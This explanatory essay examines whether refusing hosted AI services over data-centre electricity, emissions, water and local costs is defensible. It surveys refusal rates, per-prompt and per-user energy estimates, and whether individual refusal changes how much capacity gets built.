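# Refusing to use corporate AI services because of data-centre energy and local costs

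## The case for refusing, and what counts as a defensible refusal

Generative AI models such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude mostly run on company-owned computers that people reach over the internet. These hosted AI services use electricity for every answer, and the companies behind them are building more data centres to house the computers. Some people decline to use hosted AI because they object to the electricity use, the greenhouse gases from generating that electricity, higher power bills for other households, or the noise, water use and air pollution around data centres. Some refuse altogether, and others only for certain purposes. Schools and firms can refuse too.

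*A survey of generative AI adoption and perceived productivity among scientists* (O'Brien, Parker and colleagues, 2025) provides one of the few direct counts of people's reasons for not using AI. It covers 868 scientists who write code, surveyed in July and August 2025. They were a convenience sample, almost all from American universities, and many were graduate students. Only those who had never tried AI coding tools, or did not use them regularly, were asked why, and 210 wrote an answer. Forty-five gave ethical reasons, the same number as said they wanted to stay able to program for themselves. Twenty-five mentioned the environment, which is about 12% of the written answers but only 3% of the whole sample, and one of the 25 said they used AI when desperate. The question also covered only research programming, so scientists who avoid AI for that may still use it for other things.

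Simply not using AI is much more common than refusing to use it. *Why don't people use chatbots?* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 American adults, found that 51% never use a chatbot, and 60% of those gave lack of interest as a major reason. The environment was not among the five reasons Pew offered them. Verasight's *"I don't need it" is the top reason Americans skip AI*, a 2025 poll of 517 non-users, did include it, and 12% chose it, while 53% said they had no need of AI. Even people who deliberately avoid AI may not be acting on principle. *Generative AI Practices, Literacy, and Divides* (2025), an Italian survey, classed 59.5% of its non-users as deliberate, but that group included people who simply saw no use for a chatbot.

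How many people cite the environment as a reason for not using AI depends heavily on how the question is asked. *Taking no seriously* (Kaye, 2026), a survey by the AI company Inflection, asked about 100 Americans why they had not used a chatbot in the past week. About 7% mentioned the environment unprompted, but 62% ticked it when the same group was then shown a checklist of 25 reasons. Kaye concludes that the environment is a respectable way of voicing a wider distrust of AI companies. That may be right, but the same gap would appear if people sincerely objected on environmental grounds but their main reason was that they had no use for the product.

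Concern is growing among students, though it stops few of them from using AI. Stephenson and Armstrong (2026), in *Student Generative AI Survey 2026*, polled 1,054 British undergraduates and found that 23% called environmental impact a reason to use AI less for their studies, up from 15% a year before. Yet 95% of the students used AI in some form, so at least three-quarters of those with the environmental concern also used it. By contrast, Gow and Illingworth (2026), in *It is a temptation to get it to do the work…*, report initial results covering over 7,000 British students in which 30% did not use generative AI and over half said that ethical and environmental concerns discouraged them. Their summary does not separate environmental concerns from other ethical ones. *LOCO 2026 Lightning Talk Abstracts* (2026) cites a finding by Laachach and Sadiku-Dushi that people who use generative AI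 more intensively tend to be less aware of its environmental impact, although this correlation does not show whether awareness discourages use or habitual use keeps people from learning about the impact.

The refusal described in interviews and classroom work is mostly partial. *Where's the Line?* (Krusberg, 2025) describes physics students at the University of Chicago writing their own policies on AI use. Some of them, though Krusberg gives no count, limited or avoided AI because of its energy consumption, even where it might have helped them, and wrote about the tension with academic and social pressure. *Relief or displacement?* (2025) reports interviews with 22 American teachers, a few of whom had environmental objections. One had cut back after learning about water use but still used AI a few times a week. Another, perhaps the most vocal opponent in the school, used it weekly. Florence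 Achery, who runs a yoga-retreat business and appears in the BBC's *The people refusing to use AI*, takes a firmer position and vows to stay away from AI, partly because of the energy that data centres need.

People also refuse over copyright, labour or military use. The artists in *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender* (2026), for example, refuse over the use of their own work. Those grounds depend on other evidence and are outside the scope of this discussion.

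### What happens when someone sends a prompt

When a user types a prompt, the text travels from their phone or laptop to a data centre. The data centre contains racks of computers with specialised chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), and the equipment that powers and cools them. The chips compute the reply one fragment of a word at a time, and each fragment takes a vast number of multiplications, so a long reply generally uses more electricity than a short one. Nearly all of that electricity ends up as heat, which fans, chillers or evaporating water must carry away. In *Where Does AI Leave a Footprint?*, Dangol, Wolfe and colleagues (2026) taught this process to 16 children aged 6 to 12. Several of the children had thought that electricity powered the device while the AI itself ran on information.

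Engineers call the work of answering prompts *inference*. *Training* comes before it: the company runs enormous amounts of text and other data through the chips to set the model's internal numbers. Training takes a great deal of electricity for each model, whereas inference takes a little for each answer and goes on for as long as people use the model. For a refuser the difference matters. Someone who skips a prompt saves the inference directly, but the training of that model has already happened, and refusal can affect training only by changing what the company decides to train next. (A model that runs on the user's own machine moves the inference out of the data centre and onto the user's own electricity bill.)

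Power, measured in watts, is the rate at which a device uses electricity, and energy is power multiplied by time. A 1,000-watt heater running for one hour uses 1,000 watt-hours, or one kilowatt-hour (kWh), the unit on household bills. Companies usually describe a data centre by its power. A 100-megawatt site at full load draws as much power as 100,000 of those heaters and uses 100,000 kWh every hour, while one person's prompts use energy on the scale of watt-hours.

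Outsiders can rarely meter a single prompt, so they estimate it. The calculator that Dangol and colleagues built for the children uses a method of this form:

energy per prompt = running time × power drawn by the equipment × PUE

Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is a data centre's total electricity use divided by the electricity its computers use. With a PUE of 1.2, each watt-hour of computing requires another 0.2 watt-hours for cooling and other overheads. Multiplying the energy by the local grid's carbon intensity (grams of carbon dioxide per kWh) gives the emissions, and multiplying it by a similar factor for water gives the water use. The result is an *attributed footprint*, the share of a system's total that an accounting rule assigns to one user. It can differ from the *marginal effect*, which is how much less electricity the world would have used, and how much less carbon it would have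 emitted, if that person had not made the request.

### The argument, premise by premise

Refusers seldom lay their reasoning out in steps, though the steps are easy enough to recover. ACCU's *Why I Don’t Use AI*, an essay from an association of programmers, complains that the industry will never try to curb its energy use while it believes that more resources bring more success, and adds that data centres often harm the places around them, many of them already poor. Put as an argument for personal abstention, the case runs like this:

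1. My use of a hosted AI service adds to the demand for computing.
2. Demand for computing leads companies to build more data-centre capacity.
3. That capacity raises emissions, electricity bills and the burdens on host communities.
4. Contributing to these harms, or taking part in the practice that causes them, gives me a reason to abstain.
5. Nothing outweighs that reason.

Therefore I ought to abstain.

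The popular form of premise 1 is that every query counts. ABC News' *AI is an energy and water hog* (2026) tells readers that each online query increases their environmental footprint. It is hard to deny that each query makes chips do work, but the argument needs "demand" in a stronger sense, as something that companies notice and respond to, and that is open to doubt. *Against Vibes Part 2* (Bowman 2026), a computer scientist's essay on the ethics of using these models, points out that investors' money and debt sustain the industry far more than its revenue does. Bowman suspects that most subscriptions lose money for the companies, which might even be better off if people boycotted them. But a company can show its investors a large number of users whether or not those users are profitable, so a free account may still count as demand.

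There is a gap between premises 1 and 2. Premise 2 is plausible for demand as a whole, since nobody would build data centres for a service without users. It doesn't follow that one person's demand leads to any extra building, because companies add capacity in large units and plan it on forecasts. Bowman says that an individual's use has no effect on whether new data centres are built. A related objection is that each prompt uses little energy. Willison, a software developer, quotes the writer Andy Masley's verdict that "Worrying about your personal use of ChatGPT is wasted time" when climate change offers more serious problems to work on. Innes (2026), in *Should we worry about the environmental impact of our own use*, finds informed people on both sides, some urging restraint and others calling individual use negligible. They may be addressing different points, since a footprint can be small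 and still real. The objection that a person's footprint is small also differs from the objection that their choice changes nothing.

Premise 3 includes harms that affect different people. Carbon dioxide warms the whole planet, a higher electricity rate falls on the customers of one utility, and noise reaches the people who live next door. *Draining water and straining grids*, written by Rebbani for the campaign group Greenpeace, lists disputes over water, electricity costs, pollution and land in India, Australia, Chile, Europe and the United States. These objections are good evidence that communities have a grievance, but other evidence is needed to show how large each harm is and whether data centres caused it. The argument can start with just one of these harms, so a refuser who was wrong about bills could still be right about emissions, though the reason for refusing would be weaker.

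Bowman has two complaints about the emissions argument. The first is that the harm depends on how a utility generates its electricity, and renewables are growing. That is a fair demand for facts about actual grids. The second is that an argument from resource use depends on technology, and Bowman asks whether AI would become ethical once it became efficient. This seems less damaging than Bowman thinks, because an objection to a harm ought to lapse when the harm does, and a refuser can accept that without embarrassment.

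Premise 4 offers two routes to a reason for refusing. On the contribution route, my using the service has to make the harm worse, or at least have some chance of doing so, so the argument must close the gap between premises 1 and 2. On the participation route, it's enough that the practice is wrongful and that I take part in it, much as someone might refuse to buy stolen goods even though the theft is over and the thief will sell them to somebody else. This route can still supply a reason if one person's refusal changes nothing, but it has to explain what makes a user a participant in the building of data centres, and why this use of electricity is wrong when so many others are not.

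The weighing in premise 5 depends on what the AI is used for. In their own study, Dangol and colleagues could have used less energy by showing the children a mock-up, but they chose a real model because they doubted that a mock-up would let the children experiment properly. They estimated the resulting emissions at one to two kilograms of carbon dioxide and listed that as a limitation of their method. The children also argued over whether particular questions were worth asking. This sort of weighing leads to selective refusal, where a person gives up the joke image but keeps the help with a hard document. Total refusal requires premise 5 to hold for every use. Bowman would reject the weighing, since on Bowman's view no amount of pleasure or other benefit can make up for harm. For someone who holds that view, the dispute is almost entirely about whether using AI causes harm.

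### Three things "defensible" can mean

Calling a refusal defensible can mean that it is permissible, that good reasons support it, or that everyone has a duty to refuse.

To call refusal permissible is to claim only that the refuser does nothing wrong. This can be true even if all five premises are false, because people are ordinarily free not to use a product, for a poor reason or for none. A piece published by the National Education Policy Center (NEPC) at the University of Colorado seems to take a similar view. It rejects a full ban and speaks of "making 'no' a viable option", comparing this to travellers opting out of facial recognition at American airports.

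Even so, refusing isn't automatically permissible, because it can burden other people. A student's partners on a group project may have to do the work that AI would have done, or a consultant may bill a client for hours that a model would have saved. One of the teachers in *Relief or displacement?* worried about AI's carbon footprint and also described 80-hour weeks in which grading and lesson plans got in the way of good teaching. If that teacher gave up AI entirely, pupils might bear part of the burden. I think whether this makes the refusal wrong depends on what the refuser owes these people.

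If someone's refusal to use AI deprives other people of a benefit, that loss makes the refusal wrong only if the refuser owes them the benefit and has no other reasonable way to provide it. A consultant can tell a client in advance and let the client hire someone else. Pupils can't change teachers so easily, but a teacher owes them good lessons, which many teachers give without AI.

If refusing AI disadvantages only the person who refuses, nobody else has grounds to object. Some students complained to Stephenson and Armstrong that classmates who used AI were getting higher marks than they got without it, which may be unfair to those who abstain but is not a reason to criticise them. An institution has more to justify than a single student because it refuses on behalf of others. In the same survey, 68% of undergraduates thought it essential to understand and use generative AI effectively,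 and a university that withheld it would owe them an explanation.

Saying that good reasons support refusal is a stronger claim than saying that the refuser does nothing wrong, because it means they also have a real consideration in favour of abstaining. For this claim to hold, premise 3 must be true of at least one harm, and one of the two routes in premise 4 must connect that harm to the user. The claim can hold even if premise 5 is false, because a good reason may be outweighed by a better one, and two people who agree on every fact may reasonably choose differently. A person who sincerely believes a badly inflated figure for water use may be blameless in refusing and still have less reason to refuse than they think.

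Bowman's essay denies that resource use creates any duty to abstain, yet Bowman largely refuses to pay for generative models, having spent $10 on experiments. Bowman calls this an important line to draw but doubts that it has any direct effect. These positions are consistent because Bowman treats refusal as worthwhile for someone who wants to deny the industry power, and does not ask everyone to stop using the technology.

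A universal obligation needs far more. The reason in premise 4 must apply to every user and be weighty enough that ignoring it is wrong rather than merely regrettable. Premise 5 must also hold for every user and every use, including use by a blind reader, which even Sabine Zetteler, a committed refuser in the BBC article, is glad of. The article also describes a marketing worker, under the name Jackie Adams, who resisted AI on environmental grounds until her employer made her cut her budget, and who came to feel that holding out would damage her career. Visual artists face similar pressure. In *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace* (2026), people who avoid AI themselves describe clients giving them AI-generated images to work from. If Adams did nothing wrong by giving in, the universal claim is false. Its defender could argue instead for a narrower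 duty, such as forgoing uses that bring little benefit and are easy to do without. That duty would still need premises 1 to 4, but it would no longer have to outweigh anyone's livelihood.

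## How much energy, carbon and water one person's use accounts for

A chatbot uses about 0.3 watt-hours (Wh) of electricity to answer a typical typed question, roughly what a microwave oven uses in a second. A coding agent, a program in which a model works through many steps by itself, can use several hundred times as much on one request. These are attributed footprints, so they depend on what the estimator includes in the total and counts as one use. Those two choices explain most of the disagreement between published figures.

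### What goes into a per-prompt figure

The most detailed measurement comes from Google. In *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025) logged the power drawn by the machines that served the Gemini app, added the data centres' overheads and divided the total by the number of prompts. The result for May 2025 was 0.24 Wh per text prompt. AI chips used 0.14 Wh of that, ordinary processors and memory 0.06 Wh, idle machines held in reserve 0.02 Wh, and cooling and other overheads 0.02 Wh. Counting only the chips, and only in Google's most efficient data centres, would have given 0.10 Wh. The measurement excludes training, the user's own device and the network outside the data centre.

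The 0.24 Wh figure is an unusual kind of median. Google's engineers calculated the average energy per prompt for each model behind the app, ranked the models, and reported the average for the model that handled the middle prompt. They preferred this to a plain average because a few prompts use a disproportionate amount of energy. The median is reasonable for describing a typical prompt, but it will understate the total for anyone who regularly sends energy-intensive ones.

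Outsiders estimate the energy per query by assuming a model size, type of chip and length of reply. In 2023 Alex de Vries estimated about 3 Wh for a model with 175 billion parameters (the internal numbers set during training). Comparing that with Google's 2009 figure of 0.3 Wh for a web search produced the popular claim that a ChatGPT question uses ten times as much energy as a search. In 2025 the research institute Epoch AI assumed newer chips and a model that uses only about 100 billion of its parameters at a time, and got 0.3 Wh. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then put the average ChatGPT query at 0.34 Wh in a blog post that Willison quotes, but gave no method. Mytton, in *ChatGPT energy usage is 0.34 Wh per query*, hoped the number would end inflated estimates but complained that it left out a lot.

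Later studies found similar figures. *Energy use of AI inference, efficiency pathways, and test-time scaling* (Oviedo et al., 2026), a Microsoft study, modelled large commercial services and found a median of 0.31 Wh, with the middle half of results between 0.16 and 0.60 Wh. It concluded that some prominent estimates were 4 to 20 times too high because they left out the efficiency of large services. *TokWatt* (Bahi, 2026) compared 134 published estimates for all kinds of AI task and found that five estimates for mainstream chat services fell between 0.24 and 0.42 Wh. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have an interest in a low number, but Epoch AI reached a similar one without their data.

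The 3 Wh estimate may have been more accurate when it was made than it looks now. Elsworth and colleagues report that Google cut the energy used by its median prompt 33-fold in a year, which implies that the median prompt used about 8 Wh in May 2024.

Hardly any of these figures are complete. Of the 132 estimates in Bahi's collection that give an energy value, only one fully counts idle machines, and none of the per-task estimates includes hardware manufacturing. Training is missing too. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* (Bistline et al., 2026), a white paper from the carbon-accounting company Watershed, proposes spreading a model's training emissions over all the text it ever processes. In its worked example of a firm that spends $100,000 a year on AI, training makes up 32% to 56% of the footprint. Counting training might therefore double a chat user's total, which would still be very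 small.

### The bottle of water

Pengfei Li and colleagues estimated that GPT-3, an older model, consumed a 500 mL bottle of water for every 10 to 50 medium-length replies, or 10 to 50 mL each. People who say that each ChatGPT question uses a bottle of water are misreporting this estimate. Elsworth and colleagues give 0.26 mL, about five drops, for a Gemini reply. The French company Mistral reports 45 mL for a reply of roughly 300 words, based on a life-cycle assessment it commissioned of one of its models.

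Part of the gap comes from what each team counts. Google's number covers only the water its data centres consume for cooling. Power stations and chip factories also use water, and *Environmental Impact of Generative and Agentic AI* (Bahi, Ourici and Gasmi, 2026) finds that reported figures typically leave both out. Someone who sends 20 prompts a day would use about 2 litres a year on Google's count and about 330 litres on Mistral's. The average American uses around 1,600 litres a day, so even the larger annual total is about a fifth of one day's use.

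### Carbon by the grid and carbon by the contract

Accountants have two standard ways to calculate the carbon intensity of a data centre's electricity. Location-based accounting uses the average for the grid that supplies the data centre. Market-based accounting credits the company for clean power it has paid for, through long-term contracts with wind and solar farms or by buying certificates.

Emissions estimates depend heavily on whether they use grid-based or purchase-based figures. Google's grid-based figure for 2024 was 345 grams of CO2 equivalent per kWh, and its purchase-based figure was 94. Elsworth and colleagues used the lower figure to get 0.03 grams per prompt, including a share for making the hardware. With the grid-based figure, the same prompt comes to about 0.09 grams. The gap is larger in Meta's figures for training Llama 3.3, which are 11,390 tonnes with the grid-based method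 and zero with the purchase-based one.

A contract that gets a new wind farm built reduces emissions, even if the power flows somewhere else, but a certificate from a wind farm that would have run anyway does not. Google's total doesn't show how much of its clean power comes from each. The Decoder, a technology news site, was therefore too simple in calling the grid-based figure the real one, though it objected correctly that certificates lower the reported number even where a data centre still runs on fossil fuels. Clean-power purchases now have a large effect on that number. ESG Today's *Google Cuts Operational Emissions* reports that in 2025 the company's electricity use rose 37% while the emissions it reports from its own operations and power fell 2%.

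Neither method shows how extra demand affects the power system. Bistline and colleagues point to a long-run marginal rate, which counts the emissions of power plants built because demand keeps growing. They think it may suit data centres better in theory, though accountants rarely use it and disagree about how to calculate it. They also note that about 30% of planned American data-centre capacity is to have its own generators on site, nearly three-quarters of them burning natural gas. A grid average leaves these generators out. The yearly totals below use the American grid average of 341 grams per kWh. Counting a company's purchases would usually lower these totals, while counting on-site gas turbines could raise them.

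### Reasoning, pictures, video and agents

The 0.3 Wh figure describes a short question with a short answer. Energy use rises with the number of tokens, the words or pieces of words that a model reads and writes. Epoch AI's *How much energy does ChatGPT use?* estimates that a question about a 10,000-token document uses 2.5 Wh and one about a 200-page document almost 40 Wh, although most of that energy is used once per document rather than with every message.

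Reasoning models write out long hidden working before they reply. Bahi's central estimate for a reasoning answer is 4.7 Wh, about 14 times the figure for a short chat answer, with a range of 1.1 to 34 Wh. Nine of the ten values behind that estimate come from a single modelling study. Bistline and colleagues note that the same study put a medium-length Gemini prompt at 1.6 to 2.2 Wh, far above what Google measured for its median prompt, so the true figure for reasoning may be lower. *AgentDecarbonizer* (2026), a study of how to schedule agents for times of cleaner power, uses another source's estimate of 33.8 Wh for GPT-5 reasoning hard over a long input.

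By Bahi's figures, generating an image takes about 1.2 Wh and generating a video clip of a few seconds takes about 124 Wh. The video estimates range from 4.3 to 944 Wh, and all are for openly published models, because no company has released measurements for its own commercial video generator.

Coding agents use a lot of energy because they send the model the whole history of the session each time they open a file or run a command. A single typed request may set off a dozen or more of these calls. *Re-Reading Is Not Free* (2026) finds that re-read material makes up 94.8% of the tokens in coding agents' work. Re-reading takes much less energy than processing the same text from scratch, because the data centre stores the results of its earlier processing, but nobody outside the companies knows how much less.

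Two people have worked out their own totals from the logs that Claude Code, Anthropic's agent, keeps on the user's machine. Couch, a software developer, started from Epoch AI's estimate for very long inputs (*Electricity use of AI coding agents*, 2026). Couch assumed that energy follows Anthropic's prices, which make an output token five times as expensive as a fresh input token and a re-read token a tenth as expensive. The result, which Couch calls "napkin math", was 41 Wh for a median session and 1,300 Wh for a median day. Hausfather, a climate scientist, counted 1,138 typed prompts over eight weeks, which set off more than 14,000 model calls and used 3.2 billion tokens (*The real energy use of agentic AI*, 2026). Hausfather estimated the total at 170 kWh, or about 150 Wh per prompt, with a range of 70 to 330 kWh for the total. Hausfather ran the counts through three published methods,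 but this supports the estimate less than it may seem to, because all three put re-reading at roughly a tenth of the energy of fresh input, one of them in Hausfather's central case.

Some projects use far more than this. *WFDB-x* (2026) describes a 15-day software project in October 2026 in which one main session and 166 subordinate sessions read 4.73 billion tokens. By Couch's factors, reading those tokens alone would take at least 184 kWh, about two-fifths of what an American household uses in 15 days.

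### Three users over a year

A light user who sends 20 ordinary prompts a day at 0.3 Wh each uses 6 Wh a day, or 2.2 kWh a year. The heavy chat user is based on Bahi's profile of a knowledge worker, who gets 30 short answers and 10 reasoning answers and asks 5 questions about long documents, using 72 Wh a day. The figures for a professional who runs agents for hours come from Hausfather's logs. The table compares all three with the electricity use of an American household, roughly 11,000 kWh a year, and with the average American's emissions, about 18 tonnes a year.

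| User | Electricity per year | Share of a household's electricity | Carbon dioxide per year | Share of one American's emissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light: 20 short prompts a day | 2.2 kWh | 0.02% | 0.7 kg | 0.004% |
| Heavy chat: 45 prompts a day, many of them long | 26 kWh | 0.2% | 9 kg | 0.05% |
| Professional with agents | 1,100 kWh (400–2,200) | 10% | 370 kg (150–730) | 2% |

These totals exclude training and hardware manufacturing. The last row also describes an unusually heavy user. Couch's 1,300 Wh a day, over 240 working days, comes to about 310 kWh a year and emissions of about 110 kg, or 0.6% of an American's annual emissions. Generating two short video clips a day would add about 90 kWh a year to anyone's total on Bahi's central figure, and several times that on the highest.

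### The case that chat is negligible

Masley and the data researcher Hannah Ritchie have done most to popularise the view that nobody need worry about the first two rows. In *How much electricity does AI consume?*, Ritchie calculates that a hundred questions use about 30 Wh, as much electricity as the average American accounts for in just over a minute. In *A short summary of my argument that using ChatGPT isn't bad for the environment*, Masley estimates that one prompt, including training, hardware and idle chips, produces less than 1/150,000 of an American's daily emissions. His *Using ChatGPT is not bad for the environment* puts the full emissions per prompt at 0.28 grams of carbon dioxide, about nine times Google's own figure, so the argument doesn't depend on the most favourable estimate.

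Masley also writes that it takes about 1,000 prompts to raise a person's emissions by 1%. The fraction of 1/150,000 implies 1,500, so 1,000 looks like cautious rounding. Both numbers are per day, so someone would have to send 1,000 prompts every day to add 1% to a year's emissions. The threshold would be as low as 200 only if each prompt emitted about 2 grams, or used about 6 Wh on the American grid. That is more than an ordinary question uses but not far above Bahi's figure for a reasoning answer. A person who sent every question to a reasoning model would reach 1% at about 260 a day.

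Masley supports this by pointing out that reading a thousand 100-word replies would take six and a half hours, so a person can hardly chat enough to matter. The point is stronger than Masley makes it, because Epoch AI's 0.3 Wh estimate assumes replies of about 400 words, and a thousand of those would take 26 hours to read. Masley's argument from price, that OpenAI couldn't afford to use a lot of energy on a customer who pays $20 a month, is much weaker. At American household rates, $240 a year buys about 1,400 kWh, more than Hausfather's agents used, and Bowman suspects that most subscriptions lose money.

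Chatbot prompts add up to only a small part of AI's electricity use. Ritchie supposes that the world sends chatbots 10 billion queries a day, at a high estimate of 1 Wh each. That would use 3.65 terawatt-hours (TWh, billions of kWh) a year, while AI-focused data centres used 155 TWh in 2025. Training, video and business use must account for some of the other 98%. Ritchie thinks the largest part may be AI that people never asked for, in search results, social-media feeds and advertising, which someone refusing AI services can't easily avoid.

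A critic could argue that users should answer for the whole system, not only for their own prompts. If a billion users split the entire 155 TWh equally, each would account for 155 kWh, seventy times the light user's total, and about 53 kg of carbon dioxide at the American grid average. That is only 0.3% of an American's emissions, though it would be a larger share for someone in a country with lower emissions per person.

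### Where the case stops

Masley's argument about reading time fails for agents, because the user doesn't read most of what the model processes. In Hausfather's logs, the model's own output, which a person might see, was 0.4% of the tokens. Hausfather accepts Masley's and Ritchie's numbers for chat but says they are "increasingly divorced from how AI is actually being used today". Ritchie agrees that heavy agent use is different. Ritchie estimates that a person who gave an agent 24 tasks a day would use 2.4 kWh, which is about 7% of the electricity generated per American and, in Ritchie's words, "not nothing". Hunner (2026), a Python teacher, makes the same comparison for Couch's day and gets 3.7%. Both percentages use a baseline that includes electricity used by factories and offices. Compared with home electricity alone, Ritchie's 2.4 kWh is about 8% of what a whole household uses in a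 day, and most households contain more than one person.

Whether 2% of a person's emissions is a lot depends on what else that person could cut and how valuable the agent's work is. Couch likens a day of coding with agents to running the dishwasher one more time and says that things of that size "would make me think twice", but kept using the agents and gave money to clean-energy groups. Hausfather doesn't recommend abstinence either, but suggests using smaller models for simple jobs. Masley makes an exception for video and would avoid generating it for environmental reasons.

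Including training makes an agent user's total even more uncertain. Bistline and colleagues add 0.1 kg of carbon dioxide per million tokens for training, assuming that training a model emits 10,000 tonnes and that the model then processes 100 trillion tokens. Applied to every token in Hausfather's logs, that rate would add about two tonnes a year, more than five times the emissions from the electricity. But fewer than 5,000 people working at Hausfather's rate would use 100 trillion tokens in a year, so a popular model must process far more than that, and its training emissions per token should be much lower. On the other hand, the 10,000 tonnes may be too low. Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?* (2026) cites an estimate of 0.31 TWh for training xAI's large model Grok 4, which would emit about 106,000 tonnes on the average American grid.

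Only the companies could replace these guesses with measurements. FlowingData's *Unknowable energy footprint* cites researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, who complain that technology firms, utilities and hardware makers disclose too little for anyone to project AI's energy demand or emissions. Couch objects that even the published medians omit the length of the prompt and the reply. These gaps affect estimates in practice. Bistline and colleagues put one example firm's AI use for a year at 13.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide based on its spending, but at 3.2 to 5.4 tonnes based on its tokens. Masley, in *Reactions to MIT Technology Review's report on AI and the environment*, also wants more disclosure but denies that its absence undermines the case about chatbots.

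Masley is right about chatbots. For 20 short prompts a day to make up 1% of an American's emissions, each would have to emit 75 times what Masley assumes, or use about 60 Wh. The highest estimate for a short answer in Bahi's collection is 3.3 Wh, so an error that large is very unlikely, even with missing data. Estimates for agents are much less certain. Hausfather's total could halve or double depending on the method and on how much energy re-reading takes. Bistline and colleagues expect disclosure to favour the companies, because better data have usually lowered estimates. But those data were mainly about chat, and no company has yet published a measurement for a commercial agent.

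## Whether one person's refusal changes what gets built

The world's data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025, 17% more than the year before. In *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (2026), the International Energy Agency reports that consumption at AI-focused data centres rose by 50%. Those sites used 155 TWh in 2025, so they account for about 50 of the 70 TWh that all data centres added. The agency expects data centres' total consumption to reach 950 TWh by 2030, around 3% of the world's electricity.

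Those 70 TWh were less than a tenth of the worldwide growth in electricity demand in 2025, but the IEA attributes about half of the growth in the United States to data centres. *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026), from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, estimates that data centres used 4.7% of American electricity in 2024 and will use 11.8% in 2030. Its range for 2030 is 9.5% to 15.3%, depending on how many AI chips companies install, how long the chips last and how heavily they are used. *Powering Intelligence 2026* (2026), from EPRI, a research institute for the electricity industry, gives a range of 9% to 17%.

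Forecasts like these can be badly wrong. During the dot-com boom, analysts predicted a surge in computing's energy use that did not happen, partly because data centres became more efficient. More recent forecasts have mostly risen. *Data centers forecast to use 20% of US power by 2035* (James, 2026) reports that the research firm BloombergNEF raised its figure for American data centres in 2035 from 106 to 194 gigawatts within seven months. The IEA, however, left its projection for 2030 almost unchanged, because equipment shortages make the fastest growth less likely.

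Gas will probably supply much of the new power in the United States. Kauf (2026), in *Powering the Digital Economy*, counts 47 GW of gas generation that developers are planning or building at American data-centre sites. Only about a fifth of these projects have begun clearing land or building, and the IEA expects 15 to 27 GW to be powering data centres by 2030. Joshi (2026), in *The AI Climate Hoax*, writes that American utilities now cite data-centre demand as a reason for keeping coal plants open longer.

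The companies' emissions have risen too. *From Efficiency Gains to Rebound Effects* (Luccioni, Strubell and Crawford, 2025) cites 2024 company reports that put Google's emissions 48% above 2019 and Microsoft's 29% above 2020. Clean-power purchases have since held down some reported figures, including Google's. The IEA expects the whole sector's emissions to double to around 350 million tonnes by 2035, still only about 2% of emissions from the world's electricity supply.

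### How a tiny share per person becomes half the growth

Data centres can account for half of a country's growth in electricity use while using under 6% of its electricity, if other uses barely grow. According to Smith and colleagues, American data centres used 192 TWh in 2024 and about 234 TWh in 2025, a rise of 22%. The country's total demand rose by 2%, so use outside data centres must have grown by only about 1%.

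The extra 42 TWh comes to about 120 kWh for each of 340 million Americans. That is more than fifty times what a light chat user accounts for in a year, so typed questions can't explain much of it. The IEA reaches a conclusion similar to Ritchie's, estimating that short AI replies to every conventional web search would use under 1% of data centres' electricity. Similarly, Kauf argues that today's data-centre electricity could generate more text than all the world's adults could read in a year. The companies' investment makes sense only if they expect a surge in heavier uses such as agents.

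Masley compares a data centre to a stadium, which strains the local grid more than a coffee shop does because it serves so many people at once. He concludes that we can't tell from a data centre's total energy use whether one person's use is wasteful. That is correct, but someone who refuses to use AI may instead be asking whether companies would build less data-centre capacity as a result.

### From a footprint to a difference

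An attributed footprint divides a total into shares, so the shares must add up to that total, but marginal effects, the differences that individual choices make, need not.

Even when it doesn't affect what gets built, skipping a prompt saves less electricity than the average used per prompt. Smith and colleagues assume that in 2030 AI servers answering prompts will run at 20% of their maximum on average, because companies must install enough machines for the busiest hours, and that an idle server draws 20% of its rated power. If a fully busy server draws all of its rated power, the average draw is 36% of the rating (0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 20%). The server would draw 20% of its rating even if it received no prompts, so only the other 16% depends on use. Skipping a prompt would therefore save at most 44% (16/36) of the server electricity that an average assigns to it. The saving might be smaller,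 since chips process prompts in batches and adding one prompt to a batch uses little extra electricity.

Smith and colleagues had little measured data on how busy these servers are. In Google's measurements, machines held in reserve accounted for less than a tenth of the energy used per prompt, so the largest services may keep their servers busier than Smith and colleagues assumed. The marginal saving would then be closer to the average.

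Over several years, what matters more is whether lower use leads a company to build less. A simple formula gives the effect:

capacity avoided = use forgone × fraction not taken up by other users or purposes

Suppose someone stops using coding agents that used 1,100 kWh a year, the heaviest of the three profiles worked out earlier. That is an average of about 125 watts. Smith and colleagues assume that data centres use about half their grid connection on average, so the agents needed about 250 watts of connection. If other people or projects take up nine-tenths of the freed computing, the fraction is 0.1 and the refusal avoids 25 watts of connection. At a fraction of 0.5 it avoids 125 watts, and at 0.9 it avoids 225.

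The table shows how many people of each kind would have to refuse to avoid one data centre with a 100-megawatt connection.

| Who refuses | Connection each person needs | Refusers needed if the fraction is 0.1 | If it is 0.5 | If it is 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light chat users | 0.5 watts | 2 billion | 400 million | 220 million |
| Heavy chat users | 6 watts | 170 million | 34 million | 19 million |
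| Professionals with agents | 250 watts | 4 million | 800,000 | 440,000 |

If all 30,000 students and staff at a university were heavy chat users and they all stopped, about 90 kilowatts less data-centre capacity would be built, assuming that half of the lost demand translates into less construction. That is roughly a thousandth of a 90-megawatt data centre.

These are averages over decisions that companies make in large blocks. One person's refusal will almost certainly not change any planned site, but there is a very small chance that it will change a decision about a large one. How much that chance should count is partly a moral question.

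Economists have a standard expression for the fraction in an ordinary market. When some buyers leave, the price falls a little, other buyers take more, and sellers make less. The share of the lost purchases that turns into lower production is

fraction = supply elasticity ÷ (supply elasticity + demand elasticity)

An elasticity is the percentage by which a quantity changes when its price changes by 1%, ignoring the minus sign for demand. If a 1% rise in the price of computing led suppliers to add 0.5% more capacity and users to cut their use by 1%, the fraction would be 0.5 ÷ 1.5, or a third. If suppliers couldn't add capacity at any price, the fraction would be zero. Nobody knows either elasticity for hosted AI with any confidence, and many users face usage limits instead of a price, so the evidence on the fraction is indirect.

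### Investors, shortages and free accounts

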